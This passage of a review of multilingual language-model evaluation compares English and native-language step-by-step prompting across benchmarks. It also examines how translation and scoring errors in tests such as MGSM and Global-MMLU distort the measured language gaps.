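| LLaMA 3 70B | 82.6 → 82.3 | 68.4 → 73.0 | 60.6 → 65.4 |

Chavan and Mostow conclude that step-by-step prompts guide weaker models and make stronger ones "overthink", but sampling error makes part of this doubtful. If the two scores in each cell came from separate sets of 1,000 questions, a difference would have to exceed roughly 3.3 to 4.2 points, depending on the scores, to fall outside the 95% margin of error. Only LLaMA 3's gains in Swahili and Hausa and Gemini's loss in Swahili are that large. GPT-4's 3.1-point loss in Swahili falls within the margin. Making nine comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive, and only Gemini's loss remains significant after a Bonferroni correction.

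This calculation is too strict because each model answered the same questions both ways, so the test should be paired. If a fifth of the answers changed between right and wrong, the margin would be about 2.8 points. LLaMA 3's gains would then be significant even with the correction, and GPT-4's loss in Swahili would be significant only without it. None of the English differences would be significant either way.

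One Hausa story shows how writing out steps can lead models to a wrong answer. It lists what people like to eat: "I like milk", "My father likes apples", "I like sweet lemons". The correct next sentence is "My father likes bread", and GPT-4 and Gemini both chose it when they answered directly. When they wrote out steps, both preferred a sentence about a snack that everyone likes, and Gemini dismissed the correct one as repetitive. The answer key is the sentence the story's author wrote, so a model that reasons about what would make a better story can be marked wrong for a defensible choice.

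LLaMA 3's errors in Hausa were often more basic. It misread a sentence about climbing up and gathering a lot as one about praying and explained it as a rabbit seeking divine help, and step-by-step prompting did not correct the misreading.

### Translation

A person can translate in steps, by looking up the words, working out the grammar and then writing the sentence. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried step-by-step prompts with Manchu, a critically endangered language of northeast China. They had GPT-4o translate 337 sentences into English. Each prompt included dictionary entries, similar sentences with translations, and extracts from a grammar book.

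One step-by-step prompt told the model to note the grammar and meaning of each word before translating, and a second also asked it to analyse the structure of the sentence. Both lowered all three measures of quality. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, fell from 8.90 to 8.01 with the first prompt and 8.49 with the second. A measure of similarity in meaning fell from 60.4 to 59.8 and 59.0. Adding the dictionary had raised that measure from 33.5 to 61.1.

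These losses are small for 337 sentences, so it is safer to conclude that the steps did not help than that they hurt. Pei and colleagues attribute the result to wrong or incomplete deductions in the steps and note that they tried only a few prompts in one language.

Some gains attributed to step-by-step prompts may also come from something else. Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025), in *Please Translate Again*, re-examined a multi-step translation prompt that had achieved the best results on a standard test set. They found no clear evidence that breaking the task into steps caused the improvement. Simply telling the model to "translate again" worked better.

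### Knowledge questions

In *LAG-MMLU*, Etori, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 MMLU questions in English, Latvian and Giriama, a Bantu language of coastal Kenya. A native speaker translated the questions into Giriama, and another corrected a machine translation into Latvian. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with a step-by-step prompt.

| Model | English | Latvian | Giriama |
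|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6 → 84.5 | 75.6 → 79.5 | 53.2 → 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8 → 87.1 | 78.2 → 83.0 | 54.8 → 60.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.0 → 85.4 | 70.3 → 79.9 | 51.4 → 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6 → 87.9 | 70.7 → 76.1 | 49.8 → 52.3 |

The average gain was 0.2 points in English, 5.9 in Latvian and 7.0 in Giriama. Gemini's gains in Latvian and Giriama and GPT-4o's in Giriama are clearly larger than sampling error. The others are borderline or smaller, but all eight differences outside English are positive.

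It is less clear what caused these gains, because most of the scores with steps appear to come from prompts that also contained five exemplars, while the scores without steps come from prompts with none. Etori and colleagues credit the same English differences to steps in one passage and to exemplars in another. The two effects can be separated for GPT-4o in Latvian, where exemplars alone raised accuracy from 75.6% to 78.0% and steps alone raised it to 79.5%. Exemplars may therefore account for a good part of the other gains.

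By contrast, a step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-3.5's overall accuracy from 52.8% to 46.9% in Japanese and from 60.2% to 58.0% in English. Takayama and Frank (2025), in *Effectiveness of Zero-shot-CoT in Japanese Prompts*, tested this by adding "Let's think step by step", or its Japanese equivalent, to questions from MMLU and its Japanese version. Accuracy on elementary maths rose by 24.7 points in Japanese and 27.8 in English. The subjects with the largest losses in Japanese included law, security studies and virology.

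Their GPT-4o-mini results are not a credible measure of reasoning. The model's English score fell from 68.2% to 25.8%, about what guessing gives with four options. The program that extracted the letter A, B, C or D from each reply probably often picked the wrong one once replies became longer. That could also explain why the fall was smaller in Japanese, where stray Latin letters are rarer. The same fault may have affected GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent.

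Extraction problems also affected *Kaleidoscope* (2025), which tests vision models on exam questions in many languages. Most of the small open models did worse when the prompt asked for steps. Aya-Vision-32B scored 38.9% with steps and 39.3% without, but 8.0% of its replies with steps had no usable answer, compared with 1.1% of its direct replies. Among usable replies, it scored 42.1% with steps and 39.7% without. An unusable answer is still a failure for the user, but it isn't evidence that reasoning made the model worse at the questions.

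### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models show a similar split between subjects. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested s1, a group of Qwen2.5 models trained on 1,000 long English solutions to science and maths problems, on questions in seven languages from Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU. Increasing the limit on the reasoning trace from 500 to 8,000 tokens raised accuracy by 11.5 points in STEM subjects, but only 3.2 in business. In medicine, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 73.8% at 4,000 tokens, then fell to 71.0% at 8,000.

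Longer traces did not help on a test of everyday causal reasoning in Indonesian either, and they substantially lowered accuracy on an English test about food customs. Because s1's extra training covered only science and maths, these results could be due to that training as well as the nature of the tasks.

Xuan and colleagues tested 29 languages with MMLU-ProX. Turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3-235B's average score from 66.7% to 74.9%. The gain was 7.2 points in English, 14.5 in Swahili and 10.3 in Wolof, but only 0.2 in Zulu. As in the thinking-mode comparison on maths problems, the baseline already included short reasoning steps. The test also mixes questions that need calculation with questions that need recall.

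### Tasks or languages?

Reasoning in steps also helps with computational tasks in languages other than English. GPT-3.5 gained about as much in elementary maths in Japanese as in English, and s1's gains from longer reasoning were mostly in the sciences across seven languages. On *DeepSEA* (2026), a test for Southeast Asian languages, three exemplars with answers but no steps made models notably worse at maths and science than no exemplars, but helped most of them with question answering and summarising. The exemplars probably lowered performance in maths and science because they led models to skip steps they would otherwise have written.

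Step-by-step prompts improved scores little or not at all on English commonsense tests, but PaLM gained 16 points on common sense in Swahili, and several models gained on knowledge questions in Latvian and Giriama. Lower starting scores can't fully explain the difference, because LLaMA 3 started 17 points below the maximum on the English stories and gained nothing.

Steps may help in these cases because they let a model work out what the question means, for example by restating it in English. The restated question would then be an intermediate result, like a subtotal in arithmetic, so the gains would fit Sprague and colleagues' explanation for maths. This would also explain why Codex gained so little in Tamil and Quechua, where it may have understood too little to restate the question correctly.

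To test whether step-by-step prompts help only by making the question easier for the model to understand, an experimenter could translate the questions into English and ask the same model for direct answers. If accuracy rose less than it does with steps, the steps would also be helping in some other way.

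## How large is the gap between languages when the tests are sound?

On school-level maths, the strongest models of 2025 did almost as well in ten other languages as in English once researchers had corrected errors in the questions and scoring. The same kind of model scored 20 to 50 points lower in Twi than in English, a larger gap than faulty questions can explain. By late 2026 the leading models had almost closed the gap on a test of knowledge, even in Yoruba, but smaller models had not.

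### GPT-5's low score in French

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, tested 11 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on the 250 questions of MGSM. Each model answered each question once. The prompt was in the question's language and asked for reasoning steps, followed by a whole number on the last line. A short program from Kaggle, a data science website, extracted that number and compared it with the correct answer.

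GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap was 15.2 points. A shortage of French training text is unlikely to be the reason, because GPT-5 scored 95.2% in Swahili and Gemini 94.4%. All 11 models also tended to do badly in the same languages, so Peter and colleagues looked for faults in the test itself.

### Questions that changed in translation

Some of MGSM's professional translations change the problem. In one English question, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that price. In the German version, every glass after the first gets the discount. Four glasses would cost 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 16 dollars in English, but 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 14 dollars in German. A model that understands the German correctly is therefore marked wrong.

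Another German question asks how many girls are in the Girl Scouts, while the English version asks how many are not. In a third, an orange costs "5 times less" than a watermelon rather than 5 less.

Some of the English questions had faults too, and Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250. In one, Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah, and the task is to find their total salary after both get a 40% rise. The literal answer is about $99,077, but the official answer is $95,200, which is correct only if Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien. After consulting native English speakers about the lemon-tree problem from the comparison of worded and program-style steps, they concluded that 12 and 13 years are both defensible answers.

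Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations by picking out the questions that most strong models got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated each of these again, and Gemini then checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts. If models still could not solve a question, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the English original.

### Numbers that the scoring program misread

Many French writers use a comma as the decimal mark and a dot or a space to separate thousands. The Kaggle program deleted every comma and treated a dot as a decimal point, so it would read "2.000" (two thousand) as 2 and a price of "18,00" as 1800. The replacement program takes the last number in the response, drops two zeros that follow a final comma or dot, and removes the remaining separators. This works because every MGSM answer is a whole number.

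In Bengali, models often wrote their answers in Bengali numerals, which the scoring program did not match with the Arabic numerals in the answer key. The new scoring converts each Bengali digit to its Arabic equivalent.

Peter and colleagues tried every combination of old and new questions with old and new scoring. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Model and language | Original test | New scoring only | New questions only | Both |
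|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6 | 93.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, Japanese | 91.2 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5, Swahili | 95.2 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 |

In French, scoring errors lowered GPT-5's score slightly more than faulty questions did. In German, Japanese and Swahili, the whole improvement came from correcting the questions. Gemma, an open-weight Google model, appeared barely able to do maths in Bengali because the scoring program failed to recognise its answers.

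### The scores after both repairs

The next table compares six of the models on the original and repaired tests. The average covers the ten languages other than English, and all figures are in per cent or percentage points.

| Model | English | Average of ten other languages | Language gap | Lowest language after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 → 99.6 | 92.2 → 99.5 | 5.4 → 0.1 | Bengali and French, 98.8 |
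| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 92.2 → 99.2 | 5.4 → 0.4 | French and Swahili, 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 93.3 → 99.1 | 5.5 → 0.5 | Thai, 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8 → 100.0 | 91.6 → 97.7 | 7.2 → 2.3 | Telugu, 94.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 97.6 → 99.6 | 88.0 → 95.8 | 9.6 → 3.8 | Swahili, 81.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.4 → 97.2 | 83.8 → 90.4 | 10.6 → 6.8 | Swahili, 85.2 |

GPT-5 solved 249 questions in English and 246 in French. For the three strongest models, the gap had almost disappeared in every language.

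The smaller models still had gaps. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili, a difference of 46 questions. The repairs had narrowed that gap only from 22.0 points to 18.4. The model averaged 97.4% in the other nine languages, so its weakness was mostly in Swahili.

Repairing the faulty questions raised GPT-5's score by only 3.2 points in Swahili and 2.0 in English, so those faults can explain very little of the 27-point gap between PaLM's English and Swahili scores in 2022.

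### Did the repairs make the test too easy?

The repair method biases the results towards a small gap. If most strong models misread a faithfully translated Telugu question, the procedure would treat it as a bad translation and keep replacing it until models could solve it. A real weakness in Telugu would then disappear from the results. Strong models helped to decide which questions needed replacing, so their near-perfect scores afterwards are partly due to the method.

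Several of the errors are beyond dispute, however, and the correction for number formats does not depend on which questions models can solve. Weaker models also benefited from the new questions. In Japanese, scores rose by 8.8 points for GPT-5, 9.6 for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano and 6.4 for Gemma 3 12B. These gains would be expected if the old questions had been unanswerable, but plainer wording could have the same effect. When Peter and colleagues had a model classify their changes, the largest category was improved clarity and precision, ahead of corrections to wrong values.

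Under the new scoring, GPT-5's average gap across the ten languages is 3.9 points on the old questions and 0.4 on the new ones. The true gap probably lies between the two.

The procedure can also miss errors. One German question has "Donnerstag" (Thursday) where the English has Tuesday. Most models still gave the intended answer, so Peter and colleagues found the mistake only by reading the question themselves.

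MGSM is also a weak test of leading models because their scores are too close to 100% to show a gap between languages, and because the questions have been public since 2022, so models may have seen them in training.

### What a translation error costs

Other tests besides MGSM also contain errors. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studied English tests that the translation service DeepL had translated into European languages. In a Danish science question, a shorter stopping distance had become a shorter stopping time. In a Slovenian maths problem, feet had become metres, which made the official answer wrong.

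They had language models mark the errors in translated questions from three tests, and then checked whether eight other models had answered each question correctly. Their main statistical model was a logistic regression:

Probability of a correct answer = σ(β_T·T + β_S·S + β_EN·E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains an error, S is 1 if the English original contains one, and E is 1 if the model solved the question in English. Each is 0 otherwise. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model that gave the answer. The function σ turns the total into a probability. Including E matters because questions that are harder to answer may also be harder to translate.

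Answers to questions with a translation error were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to be correct, depending on which model marked the errors. With GPT-5.2 as the marker, the difference was 6.76 points, and 63% of the answers were to questions with at least one error. Multiplying the two gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points. Only the translated versions have this loss, so it adds directly to the measured language gap.

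The estimate is only a correlation, and it relies on errors that a model, GPT-5.2, marked. GPT-5.2 agreed with professional translators better than the other markers did, but its F1 score, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, was only 0.55. The estimate is still close to the improvements that Peter and colleagues obtained by replacing questions in most of their languages.

The errors lowered all eight models' scores by similar amounts, and removing their estimated effect left the ranking almost unchanged. A translated test can therefore compare two models fairly in Danish but still give a misleading comparison between Danish and English.

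In *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) retranslated four tests into languages including Ukrainian, Greek and Estonian. They sampled several translations of each question and had a model rank or combine them. Mid-sized models scored an average of 0.9 points higher on the new translations of MMLU than on existing ones, and 3.4 points higher on Winogrande, a test in which the model chooses the word that fits a gap in a sentence.

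A faulty translation can also make a question easier. In a language with grammatical gender, an adjective's ending may match only one answer option and give it away. Higher scores therefore don't prove that a translation is better. Yukhymenko and colleagues had another model compare their Ukrainian MMLU with an existing version, and it rated theirs better for 8,750 questions and the older one better for 2,016.

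### New numbers and more African languages

Peter and colleagues' repaired questions cover only one sub-Saharan African language, Swahili. *MGSM-Pro* covers five (Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi), along with English, Chinese, French and Japanese. It also tests whether models can solve a problem when its details change.

The researchers turned 248 of the MGSM questions into templates and left out two that contain no digits. They generated five versions of each question with new names, new numbers or both. Some versions also include an irrelevant sentence. In the problem about Janet's ducks, for example, the extra sentence is about her uncle bringing her 41 apples every week.

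They switched thinking off where they could and set it to the minimum in models where it cannot be switched off, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They prompted the models to write the steps in English, whatever the language of the question. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on the original questions and then on the questions with new numbers and an irrelevant sentence.

| Language | Gemini 3.0 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
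|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.0 → 93.2 | 96.8 → 88.0 | 98.0 → 90.4 | 98.4 → 89.7 |
| French | 90.7 → 87.2 | 89.9 → 84.2 | 91.5 → 85.3 | 90.7 → 85.7 |
| Swahili | 97.6 → 92.4 | 90.7 → 89.3 | 91.9 → 84.4 | 90.7 → 84.0 |
| Igbo | 89.9 → 81.2 | 79.8 → 66.7 | 78.2 → 66.0 | 73.8 → 58.0 |
| Amharic | 87.5 → 83.0 | 71.8 → 70.1 | 82.3 → 73.1 | 76.2 → 66.0 |
| Yoruba | 86.3 → 80.9 | 74.6 → 68.9 | 77.4 → 66.0 | 66.1 → 52.7 |
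| Twi | 77.8 → 69.1 | 46.8 → 37.9 | 52.8 → 36.2 | 48.0 → 28.1 |

The gap with English varies widely among African languages and among models. On the original questions, GPT-5 scored 50.0 points lower in Twi than in English, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 20.2 points lower. Gemini scored less than half a point lower in Swahili than in English. On the versions with new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, GPT-5 averaged 84.4% in the four high-resource languages and Qwen 3 32B averaged 84.6%. In the five African languages, GPT-5 averaged 64.5% and Qwen 24.4%.

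Changing the names in the questions made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered scores considerably. GPT-4.1's score in English fell from 96.4% to 81.5% when only the numbers changed. Models may have memorised some of the original answers, or the new arithmetic may be harder. Arithmetic was certainly part of the problem for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which in every language made calculation errors on 10% to 16% of the questions with new numbers.

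The researchers conclude that these changes lower accuracy more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. That holds on average, but English was not especially robust either. Across the five commercial models in their main comparison, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 10.7 points in English, 8.2 in Swahili, 8.8 in Amharic, 11.2 in Yoruba, 12.7 in Twi and 14.8 in Igbo. The gap with English therefore narrowed slightly for Swahili and Amharic and widened by at most about four points for the others. The large gaps already existed on the original questions.

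### Could bad questions explain the gap in Twi?

MGSM-Pro builds on the original MGSM and AfriMGSM, not the corrected questions. Its annotators were told to keep the original wording when adding slots for names and numbers, so any mistranslations in those questions probably survived.

Most of the French gap in MGSM-Pro is probably due to errors in the test, and the same may be true of Chinese and Japanese. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored seven points lower in French than in Swahili, the same odd pattern that had alerted Peter and colleagues. GPT-5 scored 89.9% in French, almost the same as the 90.0% they obtained with the old questions and the new scoring. Their figure rose to 98.4% once they replaced the questions.

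In Twi, by contrast, a large gap would remain even if many questions were faulty. Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 77.8% of the original Twi questions, so at most about 22.2% could be faulty. If every question Gemini missed was faulty and GPT-5 would have solved all of them in a corrected version, GPT-5's score would rise from 46.8% to 69.0%, still 28 points below its English score. That assumption is generous, and the actual gap is probably much nearer 50 points.

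The scores may still understate what these models can do, because the models had little or no thinking time, and thinking narrowed the gap in the models that Enevoldsen and colleagues ran with and without it. Whether the remaining gap in Twi comes from misreading the questions or from weaker reasoning is a separate question.

### The small effect of the language of the steps

MGSM-Pro also compares English and native-language reasoning in DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the original questions, DeepSeek averaged 80.5% with English steps and 79.1% with native-language steps, and Gemini averaged 85.4% and 85.1%.

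On questions with new numbers, the most any model lost in an African language by writing its steps in that language instead of English was 3.8 points, for Gemini in Yoruba. DeepSeek lost 3.6 points in Swahili, 3.4 in Yoruba and 0.3 in Twi, but did three points better in Japanese with Japanese steps. Many of the differences in African languages are statistically significant, but they are much smaller than the gap between question languages. With English steps, DeepSeek scored 92.7% on English questions and 57.1% on the same questions in Yoruba.

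The gap in native-language reasoning could be larger than these figures if the models sometimes wrote their steps in English anyway, as the models that Ranaldi and colleagues tested did.

### Harder problems

School arithmetic does little to distinguish the best models. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) extends PolyMath, a maths benchmark with four difficulty levels, to 18 more languages. These include Amharic, Odia, Tatar and Chuvash, as well as Upper and Lower Sorbian, two Slavic languages of eastern Germany with about 13,000 and 7,000 native speakers. Native speakers with degrees in maths or computer science checked machine translations of all 500 problems. They also found mistranslations and some wrong English answers in the original PolyMath.

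The combined score gives more weight to harder problems. If a₁ to a₄ are a model's accuracies on the four levels, from easiest to hardest, the score is:

(1·a₁ + 2·a₂ + 4·a₃ + 8·a₄) / 15

A model that solved everything on the two easiest levels and nothing above them would score only 20%.

Across the 27 models tested, the new languages scored an average of 2.15 points lower than four high-resource ones. The gap was 0.67 points for Greek and Polish and 4.86 for Amharic and Chuvash. GPT-5.4 had a much smaller gap, averaging 16.2% in the high-resource languages and 15.7% in the new ones.

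These small gaps are poor evidence that language hardly matters for hard problems, because scores were low everywhere. Hämmerl and colleagues limited each response to 2,000 tokens, and many models ran out of space before finishing. Gemini 2.5 Flash put an answer in the required box only about a quarter of the time, regardless of language. GPT-5.4 always did, but wrote fewer than 400 tokens per response on average, which is very little for an olympiad-level problem.

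The token limit may also distort the differences between languages. With the Qwen tokenizer that Hämmerl and colleagues used, problems in Amharic, Odia and Hindi take many more tokens than English ones, so solutions in those languages probably reach the limit sooner. Asking for English steps or translating the problems back into a high-resource language brought only limited improvements.

### The newest models

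Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* gives results for its late-2026 models on Global-MMLU, the translated test of school and professional subjects. The models used their maximum thinking effort. Each figure in the table is a percentage of the same model's English score, so 100 means no gap.

| Claude model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
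| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

If Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 both scored 90% in English, Fable 5.2 would score about 88.7% in Yoruba and Haiku 5.5 about 78.3%. Choosing a cheaper model therefore lowers accuracy much more for a Yoruba speaker than for a Spanish speaker.

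Fable's remaining gap is so small that errors in the test could explain it. Global-MMLU relies on Google Translate, and people corrected only about a fifth of the text, according to Yukhymenko and colleagues. Anthropic also excludes questions that a model did not answer or that its safety filters blocked. These make up as much as 1.7% of the test, slightly more than Fable's shortfall in Yoruba.

Global-MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so these results do not show that the gap has closed on hard maths. Anthropic's table also covers only 15 languages and omits Twi, Igbo and Amharic, where the 2025 models fell well behind. Newer models may have improved in these languages too, but strong results in Yoruba do not guarantee this. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 74.6% of the Yoruba questions in MGSM-Pro but only 46.8% of the Twi ones.

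Most languages have no sound test. According to *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026), fewer than 30 of about 7,000 languages have comprehensive tests that are not machine translations. The paper proposes using a model's translation quality as a rough guide to its other abilities, and reports correlations of about 0.9 between the two for one model, Phi-4. But Hämmerl and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.45 between translation quality and accuracy on their maths problems, so a model that translates a language well may still do badly at maths in it.

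## Should a prompt ask for steps in English or in the question's language?

If only accuracy matters, a prompt should usually ask for steps in English, and when a model reads a language poorly, translating the question into English first helps even more. The main exception is strong models in well-resourced languages, where the difference is now so small that users lose little by asking for steps they can read. Much of the evidence for English comes from models from 2022 to 2024 and from three methods that restate the question in English before solving it.

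### Restating the question in English

In the English-reasoning condition of the 2022 experiment, the model read a Swahili question and immediately began its steps in English. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Languages Are Created Equal in LLMs*, added an instruction to restate the question first. Their method, cross-lingual-thought prompting (XLT), is an English template with six parts. The table shows the template filled in for a Chinese problem about a robe that takes two rolls of blue cloth and half as much white cloth.

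| Part | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| Role | "I want you to act as an arithmetic reasoning expert for Chinese." |
| Question | The problem, in Chinese |
| Restatement | "You should retell the request in English." |
| Goal | "You should do step-by-step answer to obtain a number answer." |
| Steps | "You should step-by-step answer the request." |
| Format | An instruction to put the result after "Answer:" |

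OpenAI's text-davinci-003 responded by restating the problem in English, working out that half of 2 is 1, and answering 3.

Huang and colleagues tested the template on MGSM without exemplars. The scores are average accuracy over 11 languages, including English, in per cent.

| Prompt | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| Question and a step-by-step instruction | 25.7 | 45.5 |
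| Google translation of the question alone | 15.7 | 27.1 |
| XLT | 23.9 | 70.0 |

XLT looks far better than translation here, but the comparison is unfair because the prompts with translated questions did not ask for steps. Much of XLT's gain also doesn't come from switching languages, since it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on English questions from 32.0% to 84.4%.

The restatement seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues removed that line, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 62.0% in Chinese and from 79.8% to 75.6% in German. Removing the role or the step instruction lowered accuracy less. Replacing "retell" with "repeat" lowered the Chinese score by 4.6 points.

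XLT also made some results worse. With five exemplars, GPT-3.5 scored 56.6% on Telugu maths with an ordinary prompt and 40.8% with XLT. On PAWS-X, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, XLT without exemplars lowered GPT-3.5's average from 65.5% to 63.6%, and its Spanish score from 69.6% to 63.3%. Huang and colleagues suspect that retelling changed the meaning of the sentences, which would lead to wrong answers in a task that depends on small differences in meaning.

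### Understanding first, solving second

In *Cross-lingual Prompting*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023) had the model restate the question in English in a separate turn before solving it. The first prompt tells the model to act as an expert in multilingual understanding, gives the question and ends with "Let's understand the task in English step-by-step!" After the model replies, the second prompt is "Let's resolve the task you understand above step-by-step!" A final instruction sets the format of the answer.

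In one example, GPT-3.5 did not use the fact that a girl called Jessie was 20 years old when it reasoned in the ordinary way, but did after going through the question sentence by sentence. The table gives GPT-3.5's percentage accuracy on MGSM without exemplars.

| Set-up | Average of ten languages | German | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 48.6 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 7.6 |
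| Native reasoning | 51.0 | 70.0 | 54.0 | 26.4 | 10.4 |
| English reasoning | 57.8 | 73.6 | 55.2 | 50.0 | 22.0 |
| Translate-first | 68.4 | 75.6 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 58.0 |
| Cross-lingual prompting | 70.6 | 80.0 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 38.8 |
| Vote across languages | 76.7 | 86.8 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 52.0 |

Cross-lingual prompting beat translate-first in eight of the ten languages but scored 19 points lower in Telugu. A model that can barely read Telugu gains little from explaining a Telugu question to itself, whereas Google Translate gives it a version it can understand. Asking GPT-3.5 for steps in Bengali lowered its Bengali score by seven points.

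Average accuracy fell by about ten points when Qin and colleagues combined the two prompts into one instead of sending them in separate turns. Accuracy also varied by more than four points across four wordings of the first prompt, though all four beat ordinary step-by-step prompting.

Their evidence that the method works for smaller models is weaker. On XCOPA, it raised Llama 2 13B's average from 45.6% to 52.4% and that of an older multilingual model, mT0-XXL, from 21.3% to 32.1%. Scores far below the 50% expected from guessing suggest that many replies contained no usable answer, and the method may only have increased the share of replies that contained one.

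For the vote in the last row, Qin and colleagues had the model understand and solve each question in several languages, then took the most common answer. This vote scored about 4.5 points higher than a vote among answers in a single language. Adding a language raised the score if it made up more than 4% of Common Crawl and lowered it otherwise.

On XCOPA in Quechua, the vote raised accuracy from 63.6% to 85.8%, which is hard to accept at face value. Reaching that level would take about 15 independent voters, each right 63.6% of the time, but answers from one model reading the same Quechua sentence are not independent.

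### Letting the model translate for itself

The success of a translate-first prompt might come from its translation system, which has learned from large amounts of paired text. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, removed the outside translator. They showed a model four sample translations, had it translate the question into English, and then gave the English version to the same model.

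They tested seven models from the multilingual XGLM family and the LLaMA family, which was trained mainly on English. Self-translation raised every model's average score over five tests, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Only one of the tests, MGSM, involved written steps. The table gives the MGSM accuracy, in per cent, of the largest LLaMA model, which has 30 billion parameters. NLLB is Meta's dedicated translation model.

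| Question given to LLaMA | Average of ten languages | German | Spanish | Japanese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.5 | 29.2 | 33.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Its own translation | 16.3 | 34.4 | 9.6 | 20.8 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| NLLB's translation | 28.6 | 32.4 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 25.6 |

In Japanese, LLaMA solved nearly three times as many problems when it first translated them into English itself. It could therefore process Japanese better than its original score suggested, but did not use that ability when solving the problems directly. In Swahili and Telugu, it could not translate well enough to benefit.

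The larger model's collapse in Spanish looks more like a failed run than a weakness in the language, because the smaller 13-billion-parameter model improved from 15.2% to 20.4%. The larger model's translations of MGSM were also worse on average than the smaller model's, though they were better on the other four tests.

Etxaniz and colleagues note that all their test questions were translations, mostly from English. Translating them back may recover something close to the original, which would inflate the scores of any method that uses English.

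### The methods side by side

*Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared most of these approaches under the same conditions, without exemplars. The table shows average accuracy on MGSM, in per cent, first over six high-resource languages and then over Swahili, Thai, Bengali and Telugu.

| Set-up | GPT-3.5, high | GPT-3.5, low | Llama 2 70B, high | Llama 2 70B, low |
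|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native reasoning | 65.1 | 27.1 | 35.5 | 5.6 |
| English reasoning | 70.5 | 47.1 | 45.6 | 7.0 |
| XLT | 70.4 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 8.4 |
| Translate-first with NLLB | 65.6 | 54.1 | 46.5 | 39.7 |
| Translate-first with Google | 74.7 | 72.7 | 55.5 | 50.0 |

With GPT-3.5, XLT did no better than the single instruction "Let's think step by step in English" in high-resource languages, and three points better in low-resource ones. The parts of XLT's template other than the request to reason in English therefore probably contributed little to its much larger lead over an ordinary step prompt in the earlier comparison.

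Whatever the prompt's wording, Llama 2 solved at most about a twelfth of the problems in the low-resource languages, but it solved half of them after Google Translate translated them into English. NLLB, a weaker translator, helped less. In high-resource languages, GPT-3.5 scored five points lower on NLLB's translations than when it reasoned in English about the original question.

The ranking changes when a task needs no calculation. On XNLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, GPT-3.5 did best with a short English instruction that kept the sentences in their original language and didn't ask for steps. For news summaries in high-resource languages, XLT had the lowest overlap with the reference summaries, 22.8 against 32.5 for a plain prompt in the article's language.

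### When the question depends on its language

A translated maths problem means much the same in every language, but a question about a Swahili proverb may lose meaning in translation. To test more natural questions, Liu and colleagues took up to 100 requests in each of ten languages from ShareGPT, a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o judged that between 30% and 74% of the requests in each language needed cultural knowledge.

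One study had models answer requests both in the original language and in English translation, then translated the English answers back and had GPT-4o score both versions. For GPT-3.5, answers to the original requests won more often in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, while results in low-resource languages were mixed. For Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English, the translated answers won in every language.

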